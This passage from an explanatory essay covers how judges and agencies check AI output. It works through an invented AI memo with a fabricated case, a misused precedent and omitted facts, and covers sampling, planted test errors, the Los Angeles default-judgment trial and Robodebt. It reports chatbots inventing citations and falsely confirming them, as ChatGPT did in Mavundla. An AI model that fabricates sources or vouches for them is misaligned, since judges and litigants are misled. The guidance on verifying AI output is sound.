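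Human involvement serves purposes other than catching errors. The law requires a person to hear the parties, take responsibility and give reasons, even if a machine would make fewer mistakes. Green's argument therefore doesn't justify removing the judge. It best supports the narrower conclusion that an agency should not offer a signature as proof that somebody detected the tool's errors. The same criticism applies to Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, because it does not require a court to measure how many errors its reviewers catch.

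### From risk scores to generated text

Of these findings, anchoring by a proposed number applies best to a judge who reads an AI memo. Legal professionals took part in many of the experiments, and an AI draft that recommends nine months or $50,000 gives a judge almost the same kind of anchor. It is less certain whether a proposed argument or account of the facts has a similar effect. The fourth dice study suggests that it could, because an anchor changed which arguments came to mind, but that anchor was still a number.

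The reassuring evidence about risk scores applies less well to AI-generated documents. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi left these documents out of their review, partly because a legal opinion can't be measured against a simple outcome, such as a missed court date. Judges may also resist a generated memo less than a score. A score competes with their own judgment of a defendant, as the Pennsylvania interviews in *Ghosting the Machine* suggest, while a memo looks like the help they have always received from clerks.

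Readers can check the parts of a text in a way they can't check a score. A clerk can look up a cited case today, whereas nobody can yet know whether a defendant will reoffend. But checking a text takes more work, since a single memo may contain a hundred statements.

Lay participants are an imperfect substitute for judges. Agudo and colleagues justify using them by citing earlier work in which professionals and the public behaved alike, but Bystranowski and colleagues found hints that expertise matters. Judges also have more at stake than participants paid a few dollars for an online task, and they usually have more time per case.

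The experiments may understate the problem in one respect. Everyone in the study by Agudo and colleagues had read the witness statements before seeing the AI's rating, and the statements clearly contradicted the rating when it was wrong. A judge who reads an AI summary instead of the file has no such evidence to check it against.

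## How can one AI output be checked, step by step?

To check an AI output, a reviewer compares what it contains with the sources, then looks for what is missing without relying on the output as a guide. The example below shows how the steps fit together. The claimant, her file and the memo are invented, but the law on late appeals is real, except for one fabricated case cited in the memo.

### The memo

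A woman in England claims personal independence payment, a UK disability benefit, and the Department for Work and Pensions refuses. She asks the department to reconsider, and it upholds the refusal. More than a year later she appeals to the First-tier Tribunal, which hears benefits cases. The judge has a 60-page file and this AI memo:

> The appellant wants to appeal against a refusal of personal independence payment. The department sent her notice of its reconsideration on March 10, 2025, and the tribunal received her appeal on May 1, 2026. She says she had moved home and did not see the notice until April 2026. An appeal must arrive within one month of the notice, and the tribunal may extend that time by no more than 12 months, so the last possible date was April 10, 2026. That limit is absolute (*XJ v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions*, 2019, UKUT 913). The Upper Tribunal recently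 confirmed that tribunals must refuse appeals that are even a few days late (*Luton Borough Council v CM*, 2025, UKUT 337). The tribunal therefore has no power to admit this appeal. It should strike out the appeal without a hearing, because a hearing could not affect the result.

The memo contains five errors. It cites a nonexistent case, misuses a real one, leaves out an exception to the time limit, omits a fact that could decide the appeal, and gives a bad reason for not holding a hearing.

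The times in this table are rough estimates, not measurements, for a judge who already knows benefits law.

| Step | Time | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|
| Note the issues and a tentative view | 10–15 min | Experiments found better first judgments, but no lasting protection from wrong advice |
| Ask whether the task can be verified | 1–2 min | Untested |
| Split the memo into claims and rank them | 5–10 min | Researchers have used it to score AI answers, not to help judges |
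| Check each authority | 20–25 min | It has exposed many fabrications, but its miss rate is unknown |
| Trace each fact to the record | 10–15 min | Untested in this form; follows from known errors in summaries |
| Search for omissions | 20–40 min | Untested; follows from the fact that an output does not reveal its gaps |
| Ask neutrally, then for the other side | 10–15 min | Wording changes AI answers, but nobody has shown that this step improves decisions |
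| Write the reasons without the memo | No extra time | Untested |
| Record the checks | 5 min | Untested as a way to catch errors |

### Before reading the memo

The judge starts by reading the department's decision and the appeal form and writing down the questions they raise. For a late appeal, the judge follows the order set out in the directions in *VK v HMRC* (2017), from the Upper Tribunal, which hears appeals from the First-tier Tribunal on points of law. The tribunal first decides whether the appeal was late and, if so, whether to extend time. The judge's note might read: "When did time start? If late, is there any power to admit? She writes that the letter went to her old flat. Leaning towards refusal, but find out why."

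The note leaves the judge with a question about the old flat that the memo doesn't answer. Experiments by Agudo and colleagues suggest that the note won't stop the judge from abandoning a correct view after reading the memo. But it will show that the view changed, so the judge can ask which source justified the change. The note doesn't help a judge who starts with the wrong question.

Next, the judge asks what could prove each part of the memo wrong. A document can disprove a date, and a rule or a judgment can disprove a statement about the time limit. No source can settle whether the claimant's circumstances are exceptional enough, so the judge can treat an AI answer to that question only as an argument. Without access to a reliable case database, the judge can't verify the legal part either and should leave the memo unread.

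This step keeps the judge from relying on a tool just because the court has approved it, but it doesn't catch errors in the memo. Williams explains that in New York, the court system's approval means a tool is technologically safe to use, not that it suits any particular task.

### Splitting the memo into claims

The memo's eight sentences contain about 14 claims. The last sentence alone contains three: that the tribunal should strike out the appeal, that no hearing is needed, and that a hearing could not affect the result. A reader who agrees with one part of a sentence can easily accept the rest.

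The judge ranks the claims by asking, for each one, whether the decision would change if it were false. Taranukhin and Shwartz use a similar test to identify the important claims in an AI answer, and put deadlines, eligibility and irreversible procedural steps in their highest-risk group. Here, the top claims are that the limit is absolute, that the department sent the claimant her notice on March 10, 2025, and that a hearing would be pointless. The judge can check the name of the benefit later.

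The date of the notice is a high priority to check because the appeal deadline runs from it. For 12 months after the ordinary deadline, the tribunal can admit a late appeal without specific grounds, according to *Tribunal rules round-up* by the Child Poverty Action Group (CPAG), a UK charity. After that, the claimant needs an exception. If the law treated the notice as sent only when she received it in April 2026, her appeal would be in time.

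Ranking a memo's claims won't reveal what the memo omits, and a judge may misjudge which claims matter. For example, "She had moved home" looks like background until the judge knows whom she told. Software can do some of the work of splitting a memo into claims. *GANDR* (2026) describes a system that checks each claim as it drafts a legal answer, but its tests on 185 items measured the system's answers, not whether judges catch more errors.

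### Six checks on each authority

For each case or rule that the memo cites, the judge asks:

- **Existence:** does an authoritative database contain it?
- **Identity:** do the name, number, court and year belong to the same case?
- **Quotation:** are the quoted words there, and whose words are they?
- **Holding:** did the court have to decide the point for which the memo cites the case?
- **Current force:** has a later judgment or statute changed the law?
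- **Fit:** does it apply in this tribunal, to this kind of party, at this stage?

*XJ* fails the existence check. The judge searches by name, number and then subject, and finds nothing. Databases have gaps, so the judge should try a second one before calling the case fabricated. Until someone produces a copy, the memo's claim has no support. The cost of this search depends on the country. Liu and colleagues note that Canada has a free database with generally complete coverage of cases decided after 2001, while commercial providers in the United States routinely bill up to $100 per query.

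The Upper Tribunal's *Luton Borough Council v CM (HB)* (2025) exists, and its name and number match, but the official summary alone shows that the memo misuses it. The council had overpaid housing benefit because it failed to process a change the claimant had reported. It lost before the First-tier Tribunal and then applied six days late for permission to appeal. The Upper Tribunal refused to extend the time limit because doing so would not be fair and just. It was exercising discretion, not applying a rule that tribunals must refuse late appeals. The case also fails the check for fit, because it concerned a public body's application to a different tribunal. A summary can be enough to reject an authority, but the judge should read the full judgment before relying on any authority.

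The memo quotes nothing, but a real case about a late disability benefit appeal, *SC v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions* (Upper Tribunal, 2025), shows how a genuine quotation can mislead. A text search of the judgment finds the condition that an appellant "has done everything they can to lodge an appeal within the time limit". But the Upper Tribunal judge was quoting the lower tribunal's directions, and then explained that this is a relevant factor, not a requirement.

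Checking whether a cited case is still good law takes a separate search. Suppose the memo had cited *LS v Lambeth*, a genuine decision from 2010, to support its claim that the 13-month limit is "absolute". In a later benefits case, the Upper Tribunal cited *LS* for the general assumption that the limit was absolute, then explained that the Supreme Court had decided in 2012, in *Pomiechowski v Poland*, that such limits must sometimes give way to the right to a fair trial. *Pomiechowski* is about extradition, so a judge who searched only benefits cases could miss it. A citator, which lists later cases that cite a judgment, is a better guide. Liu and colleagues warn that CourtListener, the free US database, has no information on whether a precedent is still good law.

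Taranukhin and Shwartz expect some reviewers to accept a source that is on topic but does not support the claim, and others to read so strictly that they reject a legitimate inference. None of the six checks can reveal a case that the memo does not cite.

### Tracing the facts to the file

For each important fact, the judge opens the original document. The notice, on page 9 of the file, is dated March 10, 2025, so the memo seems right. But the notice was addressed to a flat the claimant had left, and her appeal form gives a different address. The judge then checks the department's telephone log on page 41. On February 17, three weeks before the notice went out, an official recorded that she had called with her new address.

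The memo's account of the move is true, but it leaves out that she had told the department, which could matter a great deal. In *MZ v SSWP (UC)*, another late appeal, the Upper Tribunal judge asked whether the department's actions or omissions had materially contributed to the delay, because that might affect whether the circumstances were truly exceptional.

The judge found the log by reading the whole notice, including the address, and by opening a document that isn't mentioned in the memo. A judge can read all of a 60-page file, but with 6,000 pages has to choose what to open and may never find a fact left out of the memo. Tracing also can't show whether an original document is accurate. In *SC*, the tribunal's directions dated the department's notice March 21, 2023, while its later decision dated it April 21. The appeal was late either way, by about six weeks using the March date and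 two weeks using the April date.

If the file doesn't contain the answer, the tribunal can ask the parties. In *SC*, the tribunal told the claimant to explain what she had done to appeal in time, and asked the department whether she had told it she wanted to appeal. In the invented case, the judge should ask the department about the address before relying on the log, because the department may have an explanation.

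### Searching for what the memo leaves out

This search starts from the statute, without using the memo's cases or wording. Rule 22 of *The Tribunal Procedure (First-tier Tribunal) (Social Entitlement Chamber) Rules 2008* sets the one-month limit and caps any extension at 12 months. The rule also treats a late appeal as in time if it arrives within those 12 months and no opposing party objects, unless the tribunal directs otherwise. The memo omits this provision, but it doesn't help this claimant, whose appeal arrived three weeks after the 12 months ended.

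A judge who stopped there would agree with the memo, because the rule contains no exception to the cap and the official legislation website lists no outstanding changes to it. The exception comes from case law, so the judge searches an authoritative database for "rule 22(8)", newest decisions first. The search finds *SC*, which explains that a tribunal can admit an appeal after the cap in exceptional circumstances, where refusing would impair the very essence of the right to appeal. *SC* also discusses *Adesina v Nursing and Midwifery Council*, a 2013 Court of Appeal judgment whose example of a posted notice that never arrives is close to the claimant's situation.

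The same judgment shows that the memo is wrong about the hearing. The lower tribunal in *SC* had struck out the appeal without a hearing, partly because it thought a hearing was unlikely to affect the result. The Upper Tribunal held that this was not a reason to skip the hearing, and sent the case back to a different judge.

Guides for the public can help a judge find the law, but they do not replace it. CPAG's *Too late to appeal?* describes the exception in plain language and names the main cases. However, it limits the exception to claimants who did everything they could to appeal on time, whereas *SC* treats that as only a relevant factor.

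No search can prove that nothing is missing. A checker can reasonably stop after reading the whole rule, the most recent appeal decision on it and the higher court judgments that decision relies on, provided that a second search in different words finds nothing new.

### Asking for the other side

Suppose the prompt for the memo was "Explain why the tribunal cannot admit this appeal." The judge, or whoever wrote the prompt, opens a new conversation, leaves out the memo and asks, "Can the tribunal admit this appeal, and should it?" They then ask for the strongest argument for admitting it, since the memo argued against. The judge has to check any new case or fact in the answers, just like those in the memo. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary tells judges in England and Wales not to enter private information into a public chatbot, so this step needs a secure tool or a question without the claimant's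 details.

By this stage the judge may be too confident that the claimant should win, so asking for the best case against her is also worthwhile. She waited 13 months without asking what had happened to her reconsideration. The Court of Appeal in *Adesina* expected the exception to apply in very few cases. In *SC*, the claimant's first adviser had died, and the lower tribunal still refused to extend time because she could have appealed herself or found another adviser.

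An AI tool can argue both sides of a dispute well and still miss the same relevant case in both arguments. A judge also cannot determine which side is right from how well each is argued.

### Writing the reasons and recording the checks

The judge closes the memo and writes the reasons from the notes, the file and the law. This exposes some gaps. For example, a judge who remembers that the tribunal "has no power" but can't name a source for it has probably taken the conclusion from the memo. The judge will still remember parts of the memo, though, so its emphasis can influence the reasons.

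After these checks, the judge knows that the tribunal can admit a very late appeal in exceptional circumstances and that the department may have caused this delay. The claimant could still lose, but the judge now has to get the department's explanation and consider whether to hold a hearing, two steps that seemed unnecessary from the memo alone.

The record should include the tool, the date, the prompt and the output, then what the judge checked and what nobody checked. Two entries might read:

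- "*Luton*: genuine. Read official summary only. Council's late application to the Upper Tribunal. Does not support memo. Not used."
- "Notice date: confirmed, p. 9. Sent to old address; move reported Feb. 17, p. 41. Ask department."

Williams reports that New York's courts keep judges' and staff members' prompts as official records, subject to audit and disclosure. A record lets a colleague or an appeal court repeat a check, but it doesn't prove that the check was done well. A form marked only "AI output verified" is nearly useless. In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a US case that Williams discusses, a law firm had a written policy of independent verification, but one of its lawyers still filed documents with fabricated material.

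### Why not ask the chatbot to confirm its answer?

A chatbot asked whether a doubtful citation is real can falsely confirm that the case exists, as ChatGPT did in *Mavundla*. Asking is much quicker than looking the case up, but a model that answers without searching uses the same learned patterns that produced the citation, so its second answer is not independent of the first.

To measure how much searching helps, Liu and colleagues gave GPT-5 passages from legal documents, many with faulty citations or descriptions of cases. GPT-5 found 58.2% of the errors without search tools and 84.4% when it could search a case database and the web.

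Suppose that 10 of 100 citations are faulty, and that a chatbot misses four of those ten, roughly GPT-5's rate without search, but approves all 90 sound ones. Four of the 94 citations it approves are faulty, so an approved citation has about a 4% chance of being faulty, compared with 10% before the check. The real reduction could be smaller, because most of the passages were lawyers' work with errors planted by the researchers, and a model may be more likely to approve a case that it made up itself. Newer models may catch more faulty citations.

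*Credible, Not Always Correct* (2026), a study of Reddit posts about AI legal advice, found 15 posts (9.8%) in which people compared several chatbots. If the chatbots disagree, the user knows to look something up. Agreement is weaker evidence because models learn from much of the same text. Taranukhin and Shwartz also warn that AI systems used to grade legal answers share the failures they are supposed to detect. It is better for the judge to ask which paragraph of the source supports the claim, and then read it.

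### Signs that a party used AI

The parties' filings need the same checks, and judges may also wonder whether AI wrote them. The English judiciary's guidance lists these indications:

- unfamiliar cases or citations, sometimes from the United States
- parties who rely on different bodies of case law for the same issue
- arguments that do not match the judge's general understanding of the law
- American spelling or overseas cases
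- text that seems persuasive and well written but contains obvious errors of substance
- a leftover prompt or refusal, such as "as an AI language model, I can't"

Only a leftover prompt or chatbot refusal is strong evidence that someone used AI, and even that doesn't show how much of the document came from AI. The other signs have ordinary explanations. A specialist may cite cases that a generalist judge has never seen, a word processor may be set to American English, and people without lawyers misunderstood the law long before chatbots existed. Fake citations also predate chatbots, and Liu and colleagues point to one that a federal court in Puerto Rico discussed in 2009.

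The guidance gives no evidence of how often any of these signs correctly identifies AI use. Their absence also means little, because a user can ask for British spelling and a model can cite genuine English cases. Most of the signs are more useful for deciding which filings to check than for detecting AI use. An argument that conflicts with the judge's understanding of the law deserves a closer look whoever wrote it, and the judge may turn out to be wrong.

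Under the guidance, a lawyer who uses AI responsibly generally has no reason to mention it, but a judge may ask the lawyer to confirm that they have independently verified any AI-generated research. If an unrepresented person seems to have used a chatbot, the judge may ask whether they did and what checks they made, and explain that people are responsible for what they give the court. The guidance recognises that a chatbot may be the only help some unrepresented people have.

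Witnesses should give evidence in their own words. In October 2026 the Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil justice in England and Wales, recommended that witnesses of fact declare that AI has not "generated or influenced" the substance of their statements. Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use" to court* (2026) reports that experts would have to describe their use of AI in enough detail for the other side to test their evidence. Lawyers who take responsibility for a document, by contrast, would not have to declare that AI helped with it. The council also called for urgent work on guidance for people without lawyers.

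The fairest questions are about the document rather than its author: "Where did you find this case?", "Can you give the court a copy?" and "Which paragraph supports your point?" A judge can put them to both sides, and they expose a fabricated case without requiring anyone to prove who wrote the filing. Asking for a party's prompts is more intrusive. Williams notes that at least one New York court has conditionally protected a litigant's prompts as trial preparation material.

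### When to do the work unaided

Yuvaraj (2025), in *The Verification-Value Paradox*, argues that the more time AI saves lawyers, the more they need to check its output, so its net value to them is often negligible. Slaw's *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), a critique on a Canadian legal website, objects that the argument rests on no new empirical evidence. The objection is fair, and the balance between time saved and checking needed probably differs by task.

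The memo was not worth using for the late appeal, because it added roughly 40 to 60 minutes of work. The estimates in the table add up to between 80 and 130 minutes, but even without a memo the judge would have needed 40 to 70 of those minutes to read the first papers, trace the facts and search for the law. A better memo that led straight to *SC* might have saved some time, but the judge could not have known in advance which kind of memo this was.

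AI is more useful for work that takes a long time to do and little time to check. Matching 400 payments to a ledger by hand could take a day, while checking the AI's totals and opening the mismatches might take half an hour. A chronology with page numbers can also save time, as long as the judge looks for events it leaves out. Working without AI is better for a short question with a small file, for assessing whether a witness is truthful, and when the judge can't search an authoritative database.

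Williams lists five options for a lawyer who finds that checking takes a lot of effort. The lawyer can decline the task, do it without the tool, use the tool only for the parts that are easy to verify, check everything anyway, or check what is practical and accept the remaining risk. The last option is much harder for a judge to justify. A lawyer can explain the risk to the client, but the claimant in the late appeal has not agreed to any risk and may not know that the memo exists.

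## How can AI-assisted decisions be checked by the thousand?

The checks on the late-appeal memo would take a judge 80 to 130 minutes. An office that makes 30,000 AI-assisted decisions a year would need 40,000 to 65,000 hours to check them all the same way, or roughly 25 to 40 full-time staff. Most offices will check less, so they need a way to estimate how many errors remain and whether those errors share a cause.

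### What careful reading leaves behind

Suppose 5% of the 30,000 outputs, or 1,500, contain a serious error. If reviewers catch 60% of these errors, they correct 900, and the other 600 become wrong decisions. The share of all outputs that stays wrong is the tool's error rate multiplied by the share of errors that reviewers miss, here 0.05 × 0.4 = 2%. A reviewer who handles 1,000 cases a year would miss about 20 errors and might never hear of any of them.

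This calculation works best for scattered errors, such as a misread date in one file and an overlooked letter in another. It works less well for errors that repeat across a system. Suppose a tool applies a 30-day limit to appeals for which the law allows 60 days. Reviewers who know the right limit will catch nearly every case, but those who learned the law from the same mistaken guidance will catch none, however carefully they read, even if they catch 60% of other errors.

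When an AI tool repeats an error, it harms everyone in the same position, while an official who misunderstands the law usually harms only the people in one caseload. But the repeated error is also easier to repair. If a tool applied a 30-day limit to appeals instead of the correct 60 days, the office can search for every appeal it rejected between day 31 and day 60 once someone notices the mistake. To notice it, someone has to look across cases, for example by comparing refusal rates before and after the tool was introduced, or by reading the rules built into the tool.

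### What a random sample can show

An office can pick 300 decisions at random and ask experienced staff to redo each one from the file before they look at the AI output. If the staff work at the same pace as the judge, this takes 400 to 650 hours.

If a random sample of 300 decisions contains no errors, the true error rate could still be about 1%, which would be 300 wrong decisions out of 30,000. At that rate, the chance that all 300 sampled decisions would be sound is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A shortcut for finding the highest reasonably plausible error rate (the upper limit at 95% confidence) is to divide three by the size of the error-free sample. Lowering that limit to 0.1% takes an error-free sample of 3,000.

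Even this assumes that the staff who redo the cases find every error. If they find only 60%, the limit rises from 1% to about 1.7%, or 500 decisions. And if they share the tool's mistaken view of the law, the sample will show no errors no matter how many decisions are wrong.

Refusals need their own sample. If a tenth of the decisions are refusals, a general sample of 300 contains only about 30 refusals. If 5% of refusals were wrong, those 30 would contain no errors about a fifth of the time, while a separate sample of 300 refusals would contain about 15. Approvals need a sample too, because people seldom complain about a benefit they should not have received. To combine the results, the office has to weight each sample's error rate by that group's share of all decisions. If 5% of refusals and 1% of approvals are wrong, the overall rate is 0.1 × 5% + 0.9 × 1% = 1.4%. Pooling two samples of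 equal size would wrongly give 3%.

The same problem is worse for small, vulnerable groups. If 600 of the 30,000 applicants needed an interpreter, a general sample of 300 would include about six of them. Even if the tool got a fifth of this group's cases wrong, those six cases would include no errors about a quarter of the time. The office could check 200 of the 600 cases, or all of them, but only if its data identify them. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), an inquiry into automated welfare debts in Australia, recommended that the benefits agency stop vulnerability flags from expiring automatically.

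### Planting errors to test the reviewers

Ordinary work does not show what share of errors reviewers catch, because nobody counts the errors that everyone missed. A supervisor can measure this share by inserting known errors into outputs that experts have already checked and mixing these test outputs into the normal workload. The supervisor then has to remove the test outputs before any decision goes out.

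Suppose reviewers find 30 of 50 planted errors, a catch rate of 60%. If they also find 900 real errors that year, the outputs probably contained about 900 ÷ 0.6 = 1,500 real errors, and the reviewers missed about 600. This estimate is rough because it relies on only 50 planted errors. The true catch rate could plausibly be from 46% to 72%, so the reviewers may have missed between 350 and about 1,060 errors.

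The result also depends on which errors the supervisor plants. Reviewers will probably find most invented cases and few missing letters, so a test made only of fake citations would overstate how well they catch errors. A better set includes a changed date, a dropped exception and a deleted sentence that helped the applicant. It also matters how often reviewers reject sound outputs, since a reviewer who rejects everything would catch every planted error. Planting errors may make reviewers more alert, as people searching luggage images missed fewer items when the items were common. The measured catch rate could then be higher than the rate on an ordinary day.

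None of the courts and agencies discussed so far has published such a test, so the case for it rests on reasoning. A study in Los Angeles came close by measuring how many defects reviewers caught in real cases that experts had already examined.

### The Los Angeles default judgments

A US court can give a default judgment, a win for the plaintiff without a trial, when the defendant does not respond. Only 6% of defendants respond in debt collection cases at the Superior Court of Los Angeles County, so court staff are often the only people who check the claim. They receive as many as 30,000 requests for default judgment a year. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) estimates that staff attorneys spend about four minutes on each request, checking more than a dozen legal requirements. The files in the paper's sample averaged 55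 pages.

The researchers first audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment to debt buyers, companies that buy unpaid debts and sue to collect them. Three law students checked each case separately, following guidelines that lawyers had written with the court's judges and attorneys. The researchers used the majority answer. Each check took 14 minutes on average. In 4% of the cases, a major defect should have prevented judgment, such as a claim filed after the four-year time limit. In 10%, the court should have awarded less, and 32% contained errors that the plaintiff should have corrected before judgment.

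These errors came from manual review, which is the right comparison for an AI tool. At 30,000 cases a year, a 4% error rate would mean 1,200 wrongful judgments. The 4% estimate rests on only seven or eight cases, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 2% and 8%. The audit also found that, in a random sample of 92 requests, six had a defect that should have led to rejection, and the court rejected none.

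The team then built an assistant that checks seven requirements, including the balance owed, the date of the last payment and the chain of companies that owned the debt. For each requirement, the software:

- converts the scanned filings to text and retrieves the most relevant pages
- asks a language model, GPT-4.1, to pick out the quotations and tables that bear on the requirement
- looks for each one in the original filing and discards any it can't find
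- has the model write a recommendation and a short explanation from the passages that remain

The reviewer can open the original page with the passage highlighted. The model can only quote from what the search retrieved, so this design rules out invented quotations, but the search can still miss a relevant page.

Worledge and colleagues tested the assistant by giving 66 law students 80 minutes of training and randomly assigning them to review cases with or without it. Students had up to 10 minutes per case. Those with the assistant were 6.0% more accurate on the average requirement (about 94% versus 88%) and 25.9% faster (roughly 37 seconds per requirement versus 49). The assistant helped most when students had to search many pages for one fact. Errors about the balance owed, for instance, fell by 62%.

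The results look less decisive when the defects are counted separately.

| Type of defect | Cases with the defect | Caught without assistant | Caught with assistant | Sound cases accepted without assistant | Sound cases accepted with assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Should prevent judgment | 11 | 73% | 82% | 82% | 91% |
| Should reduce the award | 18 | 61% | 94% | 93% | 91% |
| Plaintiff should correct | 44 | 86% | 89% | 69% | 82% |

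Detection of the most serious defects improved from 73% to 82%, but this is a difference of only one case, nine caught instead of eight. Most of the extra accuracy came from fewer false alarms. When students rejected a case over the date of last payment, those with the assistant were right 57% of the time, compared with 41% for those without it. Fewer false alarms would save a court work, but the Los Angeles court's main problem was approving bad claims, and the trial offers much less evidence on that.

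Worledge and colleagues also looked for over-reliance by counting the cases in which the assistant was wrong, students who used it followed its advice, and students without it got the answer right. There were only a few such cases for each requirement, but they occurred across the requirements. Students caught most of the assistant's mistakes, and they gained more from following correct advice than they lost from following bad advice. It is less clear how much the students added to the assistant's own accuracy. Averaged over the seven requirements, the assistant alone was right about 93% of the time and students who used it about 94%, a difference the researchers did not find statistically significant.

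Several features of the trial limit what a court can conclude from it. The students were new to the work, while court staff may have handled hundreds of cases. The students also had a checklist and more than twice the usual time, which probably made the unassisted group better than staff in a busy office. But the website marked any requirement a student had not reached within 10 minutes as satisfied, which may have counted against the slower, unassisted group. The trial was also too short to show whether people would stop checking after months of mostly good advice. The team plans a year-long study with the court.

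In one of its tests, researchers replaced defendants' names in 155 cases with names that suggest a different race or gender and ran the assistant again. The assistant's average accuracy changed by less than one percentage point. An agency could easily run the same test on thousands of files overnight, though it would not detect bias linked to addresses or spending patterns.

The assistant and the answer key used the same list of legal requirements, so if that list had misstated the law, the assistant could have scored well while recommending unlawful judgments. Lawyers and judges wrote the list together, which makes such a mistake less likely. In Australia, officials built a system on a legal premise that government lawyers had already questioned.

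### Robodebt

Between July 2015 and November 2019, the Australian government used an automated system, now known as Robodebt, to find people who had supposedly been overpaid welfare. The system used fixed rules and simple arithmetic, not generative AI. As the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) explains, it took a person's annual income from tax records, divided it evenly across the year's 26 fortnights, and compared the average with what the person had reported for each fortnight on benefits. If the average was higher, the department invited the person to prove they had not under-reported. If they didn't, the department demanded the money back.

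An invented example shows how this creates a false debt. Australia's tax year starts in July. A student earns nothing from July to December, correctly reports this, and receives A$600 a fortnight in benefits. In January she leaves the benefit for a job that pays A$2,000 a fortnight. By the end of June she has earned A$26,000, an average of A$1,000 over the year's 26 fortnights. The system therefore calculates that she failed to report A$1,000 in each of the 13 fortnights when she was on benefits. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100, she seems to have been overpaid A$450 each time, and the department demands 13 × A$450 = A$5,850, although she owes nothing. Students were especially likely to have such uneven incomes because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide, as The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*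 points out.

A reviewer who checked the student's letter against the records would find the right annual income, the right division and the right report of zero earnings. Checking another 10,000 letters this way would give the same result. To find the error, the reviewer would have to ask over what period the law measures income. Entitlement depended on income in each fortnight, and a payment became a debt only if the person had not been entitled to it. In a court challenge to one of the debts, Victoria Legal Aid called the financial year an "irrelevant and arbitrary period". An annual total can support a claim about one fortnight only if other evidence, such as an employer's confirmation of steady pay, shows that the person earned about the same all year.

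Officials described averaging as a last resort, and the department's chief lawyer argued that a decision maker may rely on the best evidence available at the time, since people had a chance to correct it. The royal commission replied that the evidence must be able to support the decision, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023). The commission's argument is stronger, because an annual average does not prove what a person earned each fortnight, even if the person never corrected it. Officials had also relied on a real section of the Social Security Act, but it allowed a form of averaging only in specific circumstances.

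In 2014, before the scheme began, the department compared cases and found that just over 95% of debts calculated by averaging differed from the manually calculated amount. Some differences may have been small, but the department should have stopped the project until somebody explained the result. The same year, a government lawyer advised that debts based on averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. In a later version of the scheme, about 48% of the people who received a first letter ended up with no debt.

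Outside oversight also failed. In April 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, concluded that the system met legal requirements. The Ombudsman relied heavily on an assurance from the department responsible for welfare policy, and the National Anti-Corruption Commission later found that an official in that department had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. Auditors are harder to mislead if they draw the sample themselves, ask for both the legal advice and the instructions given to the lawyer, and compare the tool's rules directly with the statute.

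The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021). The court approved a settlement that added A$112 million, including legal costs, to the refunds.

### What appeals and complaints miss

Some of these people did appeal. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* reports that the royal commission identified 431 cases in which the appeals tribunal was not satisfied that a debt was accurate because the department had used averaging. In another 114, the tribunal accepted averaging, but the commissioner found that it had not considered the relevant law. These 545 decisions amount to about one for every 800 people with an unlawful debt.

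The appeals did reveal the legal error. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, ruled that averaging could not prove a debt, and he did so again four more times that year. The department neither appealed nor changed its practice. Hearings at that level were private and the decisions unpublished, so other recipients had little chance of learning about the rulings. An appeal by the department would have moved the dispute to a public level. The scheme continued for more than two and a half years after Carney's first ruling.

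Appeals are a poor way to estimate an error rate. The tribunal rejected averaging in 79% of the 545 cases, but that share may not hold for people who did not appeal, because those who do may have stronger cases or better advice. A low number of appeals is also poor evidence that decisions are sound. The government recovered money from 88% of the people it pursued, but that does not show the debts were real. The Federal Court of Australia observed that many recipients were ill-equipped to understand or challenge the claims. Similarly, 94% of defendants in Los Angeles did not respond, which is little indication of whether they owe the money.

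An office can partly fill this gap by contacting a random sample of people who did not appeal and asking whether they understood the decision and whether its facts were right. In the asylum summarising pilot, for example, applicants could have spotted omissions that officials had no reason to suspect. Such a survey would not reveal every legal error, since people may wrongly believe a decision is lawful.

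Appeals and complaints are most useful as warnings. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that the agency alert senior officials to tribunal cases with significant legal issues, and that the tribunal publish such decisions. It also proposed creating a body to audit automated decisions and giving the public access to the rules and algorithms behind them. When a tribunal overturns one decision because of a rule built into a tool, the agency should find every other decision that used the rule and reopen any that the rule may have affected, even if nobody complained.

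## Do training, checking software and office rules help?

Checking random samples and planting errors take staff time that many courts don't have. Training courses, citation-checking software and new office rules take less, and courts are already adopting them. Researchers have tested the courses and software far more thoroughly than the rules.

### A course for Pakistan's judges

The largest experiment took place in Pakistan's trial courts. In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) describe JudgeGPT, an assistant they built with the country's judicial academy using OpenAI's GPT-4 models. For each question, it searches about 129,000 Pakistani judgments and statutes, adds the ten best-matching passages to the prompt, and links to them in footnotes.

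About half of the country's trial judges volunteered. Of these 1,559 judges, the researchers randomly assigned 1,197 to receive the tool and a course on using it, 180 to receive the tool and a general course on law and technology, and 182 to receive only the general course.

The targeted course had six 90-minute evening lectures over three weeks, with homework and a final project. Judges practised legal research, summarising and drafting with JudgeGPT. They saw examples of good and bad answers, and learned to check citations and other output against the sources. The course recommended improving and summarising text as valuable, low-risk uses. It warned against open questions not tied to a particular law or precedent, because models are especially likely to make up answers to them.

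Judges who took this course used the tool about four times as much as judges who had the tool but took only the general course, according to the paper's summary. The main estimates imply a bigger gap, about 212 prompts per judge against 25, but most of the trained judges also got the tool earlier. The trained judges used a larger share of their prompts for improving text and summarising, and a smaller share for open legal questions. This is good evidence that a course can steer judges away from a risky use. The advice on summaries is more doubtful, since a summary can leave out the one fact that decides a case.

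In nearly 60% of all prompts, judges asked JudgeGPT to explain the law, a procedure or a legal concept. In about a fifth, the judge had already settled the point and wanted help with the wording or format. In another fifth, the judge asked it to do something closer to judging, such as finding the right decision, giving the reasoning for it, or writing a whole order with little input. Those prompts raise the same question of delegation as the chatbot cases in Colombia and Argentina.

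### Faster courts, but no check for AI errors

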